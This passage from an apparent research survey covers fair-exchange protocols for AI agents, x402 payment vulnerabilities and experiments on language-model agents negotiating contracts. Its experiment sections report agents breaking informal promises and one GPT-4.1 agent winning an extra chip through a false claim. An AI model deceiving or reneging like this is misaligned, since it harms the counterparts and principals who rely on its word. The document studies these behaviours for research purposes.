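In a suitable puzzle, the solver squares a number over and over, each time keeping the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. The seller knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Anyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so renting a thousand computers doesn't help, though a faster processor does. Such a puzzle therefore avoids much of the trouble that unequal computing power causes in gradual release.

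The buyer's agent could solve the puzzle instead of paying. It has a reason to pay only if the item will lose most of its value before the puzzle is solved, or if solving costs more than the price. The protocol might therefore suit a tip about tomorrow's share prices, but it doesn't suit the licence trade, because data worth 150 dollars today will probably be worth about as much next week, and the buyer's agent can wait.

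Syverson also describes a longer version for exchanging two items that both lose their value over time, in which each message makes the sender's item easier to unlock. For goods that stay useful for about three days, the first five puzzles might take four days, one day, four hours, forty minutes and one minute to solve, and the sixth message would reveal a key outright. Quitting becomes easier as the exchange goes on, but it also saves the quitter less.

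Buttyán and colleagues made the idea precise by treating the protocol as a game. They call an exchange rational if neither party gains by deviating from the protocol alone (a Nash equilibrium) and neither would prefer some other equilibrium. They proved that a fair protocol is rational if it meets a few mild conditions, such as letting a party back out safely at the start. To do better than an honest trade, a party would have to get the other's item and keep its own, which a fair protocol prevents. The reverse does not hold, since Syverson's protocol is rational but not fair.

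The proof that the protocol is rational assumes that the buyer's item is worthless by the time the puzzle is solved. It also assumes that the seller counts its own item as lost once it has sent the encrypted version, so it saves nothing by keeping the key, and that a seller that encrypts junk suffers a penalty far larger than the value of the goods. The protocol therefore needs no third party during the trade, but a third party must still impose the penalty afterwards, with the signed first message as evidence of the fraud.

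The network must also deliver every message within a fixed time. If the network can delay the third message until the buyer's agent gives up, the buyer has paid for nothing and would have done better to stay out. Buttyán and colleagues show that the protocol is no longer rational without this guarantee. An optimistic protocol with an arbiter doesn't have this weakness, since a delay can prevent a deal but can't make either agent lose an item.

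Even on a perfect network, the seller gains nothing by sending the key, and a Nash equilibrium allows this indifference. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) uses a stricter standard, the strong secure equilibrium, in which no group of players can harm an outsider without also harming at least one of its own members. Coin ripping fails this test because a buyer that keeps the second half hurts the seller without hurting itself, and Syverson's protocol fails for the same reason. File-by-file trading can pass if the exit costs are strictly greater than the temptations, because any agent that harms its partner by quitting then also harms itself.

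The standard can also cover third parties. Brice models a fully trusted third party as a player that loses whenever anyone else is wronged, so it never joins an attack, and a fully hostile one as a player that nothing can harm. A ride-hailing app is in between. Driver and passenger can rely on it because it would lose its business if people learned that it cheated. A bribe could outweigh that loss, so the model has to include bribes among the possible moves if they are a realistic threat.

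To test whether a suitable protocol exists, Brice models the possible exchanges as a graph and defines a game between two players, Prover and Challenger. Prover proposes each move, and Challenger either accepts it or makes one of the agents deviate. Challenger wins if the deviating agents end up no worse off and another agent ends up worse off, or if no agent deviates and the exchange still misses its goal. Prover has a winning strategy exactly when a strong secure equilibrium with the desired outcome exists. Deciding this is PSPACE-complete for one common class of goals and EXPTIME-complete for a broader one, so known methods can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This may be manageable for two agents and a go-between, but much less so for a large marketplace.

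All of this assumes that agents respond to their payoffs. Whether language models do so reliably is a matter for experiment.

### Publishing the program

An agent could also commit itself by showing its source code to the other side before the trade. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, trace this idea to program equilibrium, which Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In his setting, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses an action.

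In the licence trade, both agents could submit the same text: "If the other program is identical to this one, perform your side of the deal; otherwise do nothing." The two programs match, so the buyer pays and the seller delivers. If the seller submits a program that takes the money and keeps the files, the texts differ, so the buyer's program pays nothing and the seller makes 0 instead of 40. Neither side gains by changing its program, even if the two will never meet again.

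This works only if the program each agent shows is the one that runs and nobody can stop it halfway. A seller that could switch off its program after seeing the payment would have the same 60-dollar incentive to cheat as before.

Comparing texts is also fragile, since one extra space would prevent the deal. FairBot, a program that Barasz and colleagues described in 2014, instead cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. The theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If *P* is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and *P* is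 true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by the theorem it can prove *P*, and both programs cooperate.

According to Lin and colleagues, programs of this kind can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. For the licence, this includes prices of both 61 and 149 dollars, so the agents would still have to bargain over which programs to submit.

This theory fits AI agents badly because no general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do, and nobody can read a language model's billions of weights as a set of rules. Lin and colleagues get around this by having agents act through short, readable programs. A language model reads the opponent's program, then writes and revises its own program in response. Agents using this method solved several simple coordination games and a task in which they gather food on a grid. These tasks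 mostly test whether agents can coordinate, but a seller that stood to gain 60 dollars could write code designed to mislead the model reading it.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, point out that program equilibrium also becomes unreliable when someone can modify the code after the other side has inspected it. An agent's owner might update the model or rewrite its instructions. A trusted execution environment can help by proving the fingerprint of the model it is running. Schlegel and Sun report that secure processing on one type of Nvidia chip slows a model by no more than 7 percent, but they also list attacks that use timing or patterns of memory use to extract secrets from such hardware.

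A matching fingerprint shows that the model hasn't changed since the inspection, but hidden instructions could still lead it to withhold the files. A more practical option is to publish and lock only a small program that controls the money and the licence, such as a smart contract, so that the deal stays the same even if the model's decisions change.

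## How can an agent pay for a service without trusting the seller?

Many agents buy from web services they have never used before and may never use again, often for a few cents at a time. The most widely used standard for these payments is x402, which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. It is named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had gone unused since it was first specified.

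Suppose the seller's server offers one of the ten data files for 10 dollars. A purchase goes like this:

1. The buyer's agent asks the server for the file.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The buyer's agent signs an authorisation for that payment and repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. The server passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that checks the signature and the buyer's balance.
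5. The server prepares the file.
6. The facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, which moves the money.
7. The server sends the file.

According to Polygon, a blockchain network with its own x402 facilitators, the buyer needs only two round trips and no account with the seller. But x402 is not a fair exchange. The server can carry out the last three steps in different orders, and each order puts at least one party at risk. If the server sends the file straight after the facilitator's check, the seller may go unpaid, because the check doesn't lock the buyer's money, which may be gone before the payment reaches the blockchain. If the server waits for the money, the buyer pays with no guarantee of receiving the file. If the server does the work first and holds back the result until the payment settles, the seller risks only the cost of the work, but the buyer still risks the full price.

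A buyer may accept the risk of being cheated on a five-cent purchase, because it can stop buying from a seller that cheats it once, as it could after one bad file in the file-by-file trade. The seller faces more risk, because a buyer that takes results without paying can keep coming back under new addresses.

Most x402 payments are very small. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated, by the third quarter of 2026, up from about 1,500 by the middle of 2025. More than 87 percent of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

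It is much harder to tell how many of these buyers are AI agents, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026) counted 198.9 million payments on Base and two other blockchains, worth about $52.7 million. Removing self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like it came from agents. The estimate may be low, because Hodge classified an address that keeps paying the same price as a script, and some agents buy from only one service.

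### What the security analyses found missing

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested x402 and its software against five properties and found ways to violate each one.

| Property | What it requires | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment integrity | Every delivery has a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller | The seller delivers and the payment never settles |
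| Value consistency | The payment covers the price | The buyer uses more of a metered service than it pays for |
| Context binding | An authorisation pays for one particular item | The buyer gets a different item at the same price |
| Authorisation uniqueness | An authorisation works only once | One payment yields several deliveries |
| Execution conservation | Costly work waits until the blockchain has confirmed or locked the money | The seller spends computing power on a request that never pays |

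The missing context binding comes from the standard itself, because the buyer's signature covers the recipient, the amount and an expiry time, but not the item. Each seller's software therefore has to add its own check. The gap also weakens the buyer's position in a dispute, since the blockchain proves that the buyer paid the seller 10 dollars, but not which file the money was for. By contrast, Ling and colleagues trace the repeated deliveries to particular software packages, and a better package could prevent them while still following the standard.

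They also prove a limit of pricing a language model service only by the length of its visible answers. Some models produce long hidden reasoning before a short answer, so a seller that charges this way cannot both treat honest buyers fairly and cap its losses from a buyer whose questions provoke unusually long reasoning.

Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, examined the protocol for four properties. Authorisation soundness means that nobody gets access without a final payment. In their tests, servers that delivered before the payment was final went unpaid in up to 5.18 percent of cases with an honest facilitator, and in every case with a dishonest one. Replay resistance means that a used payment cannot buy anything later, yet one live server granted access 248 times for a single payment. Payment–service correspondence requires as many deliveries as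 payments, but either number can exceed the other. On a test network, the researchers produced a case where the buyer's payment went through and the server still refused the request. The fourth property is that the facilitator must not report a payment as final before the blockchain has confirmed it an agreed number of times.

Sellers can fix much of this. Li, Wang and Wang prove that if a server waits for enough confirmations and the facilitator is honest, the chance of an unpaid delivery is no greater than the chance that the blockchain later discards that many blocks. A server can also prevent a payment from being reused by recording it together with the item before granting access. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), which examines x402 and three other standards, similarly finds that checking each message separately is not enough, because authorisation, payment and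 service have to stay consistent from one stage to the next.

None of these repairs helps a buyer whose seller takes the money and sends nothing. Li, Wang and Wang assume in their main model that sellers follow the protocol, and Ling and colleagues consider only attacks by buyers, eavesdroppers and whoever orders transactions on the blockchain. A dishonest seller may find customers easily. In one of Li, Wang and Wang's experiments, a single server with a carefully written description attracted up to 71.8 percent of the agents' choices.

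### Paying for a secret

A smart contract can protect the buyer if what it is buying comes down to a secret number. In the licence trade, the seller's agent could encrypt all ten files with a random key *t* and send the encrypted files together with the hash H(*t*). The rest is a hash-locked payment:

1. The buyer's agent locks 100 dollars in a smart contract. The contract will pay the seller if it receives a number whose hash is H(*t*) before noon tomorrow, and will otherwise return the money.
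2. The seller's agent submits *t*.
3. The contract checks the hash and pays the seller.
4. The buyer's agent reads *t* from the public ledger and decrypts the files.

The seller cannot collect the money without publishing the key. If it never does, the buyer gets its 100 dollars back.

The contract checks only the key, though, so the encrypted files could still be junk. To rule this out, the seller's agent would have to add a zero-knowledge proof, which can show, without revealing *t*, that *t* unlocks files with the ten agreed fingerprints. If the seller's agent submits *t* a minute before noon and the blockchain is congested, others may see the key but the claim may arrive too late, and the buyer then gets both the files and the refund. Until noon, the seller also has a free option like the one in the stockbroker example, since it can look for a better offer while the buyer's money is held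 in the contract.

Adaptor signatures create the same link without a visible hash condition, so the ledger shows what looks like an ordinary signed payment. Suppose the 100 dollars is in an account that needs both agents' signatures, with a refund to the buyer after a deadline. The seller's agent sends *T* = gᵗ, which fixes *t* without revealing it. The buyer's agent then gives the seller a pre-signature, an incomplete signature that only *t* can complete.

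The example below reuses the small numbers from the earlier Schnorr signature: *p* = 23, *q* = 11, *g* = 2, the buyer's secret key *x* = 3 and public key *h* = 8. The seller's secret is *t* = 7, so *T* = 2⁷ mod 23 = 13.

| Operation | What happens | With the small numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-sign | The buyer's agent picks a random *k*, computes *c* = H(gᵏ × *T*, *m*) and sends *c* and *y* = *k* + *cx* | *k* = 8, so gᵏ = 3 and gᵏ × *T* = 16. Suppose the hash gives *c* = 5. Then *y* = 8 + 15 = 23, which leaves 1 |
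| Pre-verify | The seller's agent computes gʸ/hᶜ × *T* and checks that hashing it with *m* gives *c* | 2/16 = 3, and 3 × 13 leaves 16, which hashes to 5 |
| Adapt | The seller's agent adds its secret to get *z* = *y* + *t* | *z* = 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Extract | The buyer's agent subtracts to get *t* = *z* − *y* | *t* = 8 − 1 = 7 |

The pair (*c*, *y*) fails the ordinary signature check because *y* alone leads to 3, not 16. The pair (*c*, *z*) passes, so the seller's agent can add its own signature and collect the money. Once *z* is on the ledger, the buyer's agent can subtract *y* from it to get *t*, which unlocks the files. The buyer still needs proof that *t* opens the right files, as with a hash lock.

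### Buying work that does not exist yet

Paying for a secret key works for files that already exist. If the buyer's agent wants the seller to run an analysis, the seller has nothing to encrypt until the work is done, and the buyer can't judge an encrypted answer. Recording every small purchase on a blockchain would also be slow. *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptor signatures with secure hardware and payment channels to address both problems.

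A payment channel lets two parties make many payments with only two blockchain transactions, one to open it and one to close it. If the buyer locks 100 dollars and then pays 10, both sides sign a new balance of 90 and 10 without posting it to the blockchain. Either side can close the channel by posting the latest balance. But an ordinary channel tracks only money. If the buyer signs the new balance first, the seller can close the channel without doing the work, and if the seller works first, the buyer can refuse to sign.

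A402 extends the payment channel to cover the seller's work as well as the payment. The seller runs its service in a trusted execution environment, and a second isolated program, the vault, manages the channel for the buyer. Each program registers its public key, a fingerprint of its code, and a hardware report linking the two, so the other side can check which code it is interacting with.

Suppose the buyer's agent has put 100 dollars into the channel and wants a 10-dollar analysis:

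1. The vault moves 10 dollars from the buyer's free balance to a locked balance and sends the request to the seller's program. If no valid reply arrives in time, the money becomes free again.
2. The seller's program runs the analysis, picks a random secret *t* and encrypts the result with it. It returns the encrypted result, the public value *T* and a pre-signature that only *t* can complete. The message it pre-signs names the channel, the request, the price and a hash of the result.
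3. The vault checks the pre-signature and signs a conditional payment of 10 dollars.
4. The seller's program sends *t* to the vault. The vault decrypts the result, credits the 10 dollars to the seller and passes the result to the buyer's agent.

The seller's hardware makes this pre-signature, whereas the buyer's agent made the one in the licence example, but completing it still reveals *t*. If the vault stops responding in step 4, the seller can complete the signature and use it to close the channel on the blockchain. The vault can then extract *t* from the published signature and decrypt the result. The hardware prevents the seller from requesting payment for work it hasn't done, and the adaptor signature prevents it from collecting payment without handing over the result.

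If the vault is down or the seller has stopped responding, the buyer can close the channel alone. It submits the last balance it received, and the seller then has a dispute window in which to submit a later one. Without this window, the buyer could submit the opening balance of 100 dollars and get all the seller's past work for free. The seller can close the channel without a dispute window, because money in the channel moves only towards the seller and an old balance would pay it less.

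The dispute window again gives the seller a deadline. The A402 paper assumes a network that can delay messages for any length of time, so no window is certain to be long enough. A seller whose reply reaches the blockchain after the window closes loses whatever it earned since the old balance. To reduce this risk, the seller can pay a watchtower, a service that watches for old balances and responds to them.

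In a second mode, buyers deposit money into a shared vault. The vault then opens and closes channels without blockchain transactions, and combines a participant's balances into a single withdrawal. Outsiders see deposits and withdrawals but not who bought what from whom. If the vault fails, each participant can withdraw its own balance through the blockchain, again after a dispute window. The buyer has to trust the hardware more in this mode, because the vault controls the pooled deposits as well as the messages.

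The prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second, with an average delay between 341 and 370 milliseconds. That delay includes 200 milliseconds for a simulated service and 10 milliseconds of simulated network delay on each link. Everything ran on one large server, so the test doesn't show how the system would perform across the internet.

The cost figures come from an Ethereum test network, priced at 2,000 dollars per unit of ether and a typical fee:

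| | Cost |
|---|---|
| Open and close one A402 channel, any number of requests | $3.35 |
| Deposit in the shared vault and withdraw | $2.05 |
| Seller closes a channel alone | $4.67 |
| Buyer closes a channel alone | $4.59 |
| 100 separate x402 payments | $95.02 |

At these prices a channel is cheaper than x402 from the third request onwards. But the comparison assumes a fee of 94 cents per x402 payment, and people would hardly make millions of ten-cent purchases at that rate. They use Base and similar networks, where fees are far lower, so the real saving is smaller. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad, 2026) describes a cheaper option that x402 has since added, in which the buyer makes one deposit and signs a voucher for each request, and the seller redeems many vouchers in one transaction. This saves fees but doesn't tie payment to delivery.

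Closing a channel without the buyer's cooperation costs the seller 4.67 dollars, so closing it to collect 10 cents for one request would lose money. Closing makes sense only once the channel holds a larger balance, so sellers of very cheap services still have to tolerate some loss.

### Leaving the swap to someone else

Adaptor signatures require the buyer to hold a key and stay involved until the secret appears. A company might prefer to leave this to AI agents or a custodian, but a single intermediary could learn the secret the company is buying, or fail to pay. *How To Make Delegated Payments on Bitcoin* (Taylor, Gerhart and Thyagarajan, 2026) proposes proxy adaptor signatures for this case.

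The buyer sends one request to a group of proxies and doesn't need to keep any long-term secret. The proxies complete the exchange with the seller without learning what the buyer has bought. If the buyer can later reconstruct the secret it bought, the seller is sure to be paid. In the licence trade, five proxies could buy the key to the files, and only the buyer could assemble the key.

The guarantees hold as long as fewer than a set number of proxies collude. If that number is three out of five, two dishonest proxies cannot break the scheme. As with panels of evaluators, this offers little protection if one company secretly runs three of the five. Taylor and colleagues tested the scheme with up to 30 proxies. The buyer's and seller's calculations took microseconds, and each proxy's took milliseconds. The blockchain fee was the same as for an ordinary payment.

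### Where the third party went

These schemes are consistent with the proof that two agents cannot swap fairly on their own, because the blockchain serves as the third party even though no company acts as arbiter. The proof relies on one agent getting the other's item first. On a blockchain, publishing the completed signature both pays the seller and reveals the secret to the buyer, so neither agent gets the other's item first.

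| Design | Third party | If it stops | If it is dishonest or someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Facilitator and blockchain | Payments don't settle | The seller works for a payment that never comes |
| Hash lock or adaptor signature | Blockchain | Money stays locked, and a claim may miss its deadline | A reversed payment leaves the buyer with both the secret and the money |
| A402 | Blockchain, vault and hardware makers | Either side can bypass the vault, but not the blockchain | The buyer may pay for work that never ran |
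| Proxy adaptor signatures | Blockchain and proxies | The swap may not finish | The guarantees end once enough proxies collude |

x402 has third parties, but they handle only the money. A facilitator cannot change the amount or the recipient that the buyer signed, and it doesn't check whether the file arrived. The service is also concentrated. In May 2026, three facilitators processed about 71 percent of x402 transactions, according to Ling and colleagues.

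Using a blockchain may also require trusting a single operator. Ling and colleagues note that the networks carrying x402 payments use central sequencers, so one operator decides the order of transactions. If that operator delayed a seller's claim past its deadline, the buyer could get the service without paying. Both sides also depend on the company Circle, because nearly all the money is in USDC, a token that Circle issues and promises to redeem for a dollar.

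The most serious way A402 can fail is through its hardware. If the seller extracts the signing key from its own machine, it can encrypt random data, produce a valid pre-signature and collect 10 dollars for an analysis it never ran. The adaptor signature still works as designed, because the buyer receives the secret that unlocks the random data. A dishonest hardware maker could do the same by certifying a machine that provides no isolation. The A402 paper assumes that neither happens and leaves out attacks that read secrets from timing or memory use. This seems reasonable for cheap requests, where breaking into a processor would cost far more than it could earn, but less so for a shared vault holding the deposits of thousands of buyers.

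### Proof that the code ran

Even perfect hardware proves only that a particular program ran on a particular input. If the seller's program uses a language model to summarise a company's accounts, the hardware can show which model wrote the summary, but the summary may still be wrong or the accounts may be three years out of date. A402 promises payment for correct execution, where "correct" means that the program ran as written.

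de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, separate the question of what an agent did from the question of whether that met its obligation. An agent can have permission to buy, make a valid payment and receive exactly what it ordered from an honest merchant, and still have booked flights for the wrong week. No link between payment and delivery would have prevented this, because the merchant delivered.

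The gap is narrow when a program can test the result. If the seller has to sort a list or write code that passes agreed tests, the isolated program can run the check before it requests payment. An evaluator agent or a person has to judge something like a market report. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose that the contract state in advance what evidence will count, and that no significant payment be made on weaker evidence. If the contract required an independent inspection, the seller's own report of success would not release a $40,000 payment, but the inspector could still be mistaken.

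### Why bookings need a hold

In all the swaps so far, the seller gets the money at the same moment the buyer gets the result. A hotel stay can't be swapped this way, because the guest may not arrive for three months. An instant swap could exchange 400 dollars for a booking number, but the buyer would then have to trust the hotel to honour the booking and to refund the money after a cancellation. Locking the full sum until check-in doesn't solve this either, because after a late cancellation the hotel might be owed one night's price and the guest the rest.

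Card payments deal with this in stages. A hotel, for example, first places a hold on the money, then collects it or releases the hold, and can refund some of it later. The Agentic Settlement Protocol of Mohammadkhani and colleagues applies the same sequence to agents' payments. It builds on an escrow contract that Coinbase and Shopify published in 2025, which an operator runs between the buyer's agent and the seller's booking system.

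| Operation | Who can trigger it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | The operator, with the buyer's signature | The money moves into escrow for a limited time |
| Capture | The operator, with a record of fulfilment | The escrow pays the seller |
| Void | The operator | The escrow returns the money before capture |
| Reclaim | The buyer, or anyone on its behalf, once the hold expires | The escrow returns the money without the operator's help |
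| Refund | The operator, within a set period after capture | The buyer gets back some or all of the price |

The seller's booking system has its own clock, and the two can clash. Suppose an airline issues a ticket at 17:59, the buyer's hold expires at 18:00 and the operator's capture reaches the blockchain at 18:01. A buyer that reclaims its money at 18:00 has both the ticket and the 400 dollars. The protocol therefore sets a separate deadline for issuing the ticket, earlier than the end of the hold by a margin

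*M* = *T*ₛ + *T*ᵢ + *T*_f + *δ*.

Here *T*ₛ is the longest the operator may take to send the capture, *T*ᵢ is the longest the capture may wait to get into a block, and *T*_f is the time until that block is final. The last term allows for clocks that disagree. With a margin of ten minutes, the airline would have to issue the ticket by 17:50, and the contract rejects a capture if its record of fulfilment shows a later time. The seat reservation sets a third deadline, since the airline cannot issue a ticket for a seat it has released.

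The operator is a trusted third party with real discretion. The contract stops it from sending the money to an address of its choice, but it can still pay the seller for a ticket that doesn't exist. Its record shows only that its own software logged a report of a ticket from the booking system. The protocol allows for a period in which the buyer can challenge a capture, and for an arbiter to rule on it.

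Once a payment is captured, the escrow is empty, so any refund has to come from the seller or, if the seller cannot pay, from the operator. Mohammadkhani and colleagues limit the operator's exposure by delaying payouts, withholding a share of each seller's income and capping how much refundable business a seller can have outstanding. Their August 2026 draft comes from the company that would run the service, and it gives no measurements of how often holds expire, captures fail or refunds go unpaid.

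## Do language-model agents use contracts well when they have them?

A contract helps two agents only if they can write sensible terms, recognise a deal worth signing and act on it afterwards. Several experiments from 2026 test language models on these skills, mostly in small games with exact payoffs.

### Contracts in four simple games

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where each player gains by cheating but all do worse if everyone cheats. The simplest is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with 1 point each instead of the 2 they would get by cooperating.

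A contract can change this by moving points between the players. Suppose they agree that a player who cooperates collects 2 points from the other:

| Choices | Points without the contract | Points with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 |
| First cooperates, second defects | 0 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| First defects, second cooperates | 3 and 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

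When both cooperate, the two payments cancel out. A player now gets 2 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

In the other games, three players decide whether to pay into a shared fund, an investor and a business decide whether to trust and repay each other, and two sellers can gain by undercutting each other's prices. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and compared four ways of supporting cooperation:

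- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent record.
- **Mediation.** Players can hand their move to a mediator that has published its plan, such as cooperating only if everyone delegates.
- **Contract.** Each player drafts a set of payments, the players vote on the drafts, and they then decide whether to accept the winner.

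The paper proves that all four can support full cooperation between self-interested players, so the differences below come from how the models behaved. A score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
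|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half its choices, and less often in the shared-fund game. Selection then reduced cooperation further by driving out the more cooperative models. With contracts, selection favored cooperation because the models that cooperated under a good contract did best. However, the simulation only changes how common each of the six models is, and a model trained to exploit contracts might do better than any of them.

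One good draft was usually enough, since all the players could vote for it. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81 percent of the drafts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did. The investor game was harder because its two players have different roles and payoffs. There, only 50 to 67 percent of most models' drafts made cooperation stable, compared with 83 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

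A contract can also leave one signatory worse off. In the shared-fund game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points with contracts and 1.04 without them, while the small model Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 each player gets when all cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. Claude's figure varied widely across only three repetitions. Still, an agent's principal would care about such a loss even if the group gained.

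The weak results for reputation are a concern for marketplaces that rely on it. A good record helps an agent only if other agents reward it, but these models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history. Giving the models more information about past dealings reduced cooperation further.

### Promises and contracts on a board

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract is a short list of payments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer game, CT-Bench, in which agents have to negotiate their own terms and then play under them for many turns.

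Two players, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. A player gives up a chip of the same colour as each tile it enters. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each has two green chips for the corner tiles. Seven of the other 14 tiles are red and seven are blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't reach it scores nothing. On 20 of the 80 boards each player can finish alone, on 20 neither can, and on 40 only Red can.

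In the version that tests commitment, players can only promise chips, not hand them over in advance. For example, Red might promise to pay for two of Blue's moves onto red tiles in return for two payments from Blue. When Blue wants to enter a red tile, Red decides whether to keep its promise. Every chip Red keeps is worth 5 points, so it gains by refusing once it no longer needs Blue's help. The seller's agent in the licence trade has the same incentive once it has the money.

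The researchers compared these promises with three kinds of contract, which the players could negotiate for up to eight turns before the game began:

| Contract | What the players agree | How it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in code | Who pays for which tile | A judge model writes the terms as a structured list, both players confirm it, and software moves the chips |
| Moves in plain language | Who pays for which tile | The judge model reads the whole negotiation at every move and decides whether the deal covers it |
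| Shared points in code | How many points a player gives the other for finishing | Both players confirm the written terms, and software transfers the points at the end |

Each of six models played against a copy of itself. The table shows averages over all the boards and models. Players could make informal promises alongside a contract, and the last column counts only the informal promises.

| Condition | Joint reward, as a share of the maximum | Both players finished | Informal promises broken |
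|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 77% | 60% | 32% |
| Moves in code | 89% | 79% | 29% |
| Moves in plain language | 75% | 57% | 33% |
| Shared points in code | 78% | 62% | 30% |

The code contract for moves hardly changed how often the agents broke their other promises. It helped because the agents no longer controlled important payments, and they made 38 percent fewer informal arrangements than without a contract.

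Results varied widely between models. Without a contract, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke 1 percent of its promises, GPT-4.1 broke 23 percent and Qwen-3-30B broke 94 percent. A smaller test paired different models on the boards where neither player could finish alone. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it kept 6 of its 102 promises, while GPT-4.1 kept 34 of 43. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With the code contract for moves, they averaged 65.2 and 48.5.

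Enforcement was less useful between agents that mostly kept their word. Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1, which kept about three-quarters of its own. GPT-4.1 scored about 70 points and Haiku 62. The code contract removed GPT-4.1's advantage, leaving both at about 60, but their combined score fell by 9 percent. Two copies of Haiku also did slightly worse with the contract, scoring 65 points each instead of the maximum 70.

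### Why the plain-language contract did worse

The judge was rarely wrong when it approved a payment. Wyse and colleagues found three mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, and in each the judge had confused a tile with a nearby one. This check does not show how often the judge refused a payment that the contract covered.

The bigger problem seems to have been how the agents behaved once they had a contract. On boards where neither player could finish alone, each needed two chips from the other. Each kind of contract for moves covered only about 1.3 tiles per player, so the agents usually had to arrange further payments during the game.

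| Boards where neither player can finish alone | Moves in code | Moves in plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Further arrangements proposed per game | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Further arrangements accepted per game | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Refusals to trade that cited the contract | 74% | 94% |
| Both players finished | 79% | 46% |

Without any contract, both players finished 61 percent of these games, so the plain-language contract was worse than none. The agents seem to have treated a loose agreement as if it covered everything they needed. A perfect judge could not have fixed this, because the agreement never included the missing payments.

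The code version also made both agents read and confirm a short list of terms, which the plain-language version did not, so the comparison doesn't prove that contracts have to be in code. A written summary in ordinary English that both agents had to accept might have achieved much of the same benefit.

One negotiation between two copies of GPT-4.1 shows why explicit terms are useful. Two successive drafts offered Blue a red chip for a tile that wasn't red, and Blue noticed both times. But Blue also obtained an extra green chip by falsely claiming that it could reach the goal without help. Red accepted the claim even though its instructions described both players' positions. The software would enforce the resulting contract exactly as written, including the extra chip.

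### When one player is stronger

On the 40 boards where Red could finish alone, the code contract for moves raised Blue's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change Red's. The researchers had told both players to be selfish and to cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. Yet 49 percent of these contracts gave each player the same number of tiles, including Red, who didn't need any.

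Without a contract, no game ended with both players beating the score they could have reached alone. Both did so in 6 percent of games with the code contract for moves, and in 10 percent with shared points. The contracts prevented some broken promises, but they didn't make Red's agent any better at using its bargaining position.

Contracts over points were often more one-sided. On these boards, only one player received points from the other in 39 percent of cases. In one negotiation, Red asked for all 20 points that Blue would earn by finishing, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. Sharing points also gave players a modest reason to keep helping. On boards where one player controlled the tiles next to the goal, that player broke 21 percent of its promises there with a contract, compared with 30 percent without one.

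The outcome also depends on what the players know about each other. In a test with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when both players could see each other's positions and chips, but only 5.1 when they couldn't. In the licence trade, a buyer's agent that revealed that the files were worth 150 dollars might similarly agree to pay far more than 100, and a contract would enforce even a price of 149 dollars.

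### Promises that nobody enforces

Economists call messages cheap talk if they have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that such messages can still be informative if the parties' interests are close enough. But in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs, so defecting still earns more.

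In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested what four more recent models do after a broken deal. They told two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended and let each apologise in up to 30 words. Each copy then saw the other's message and chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take over some of the other agent's penalty points. The table covers cases where the agent had defected and its partner had cooperated.

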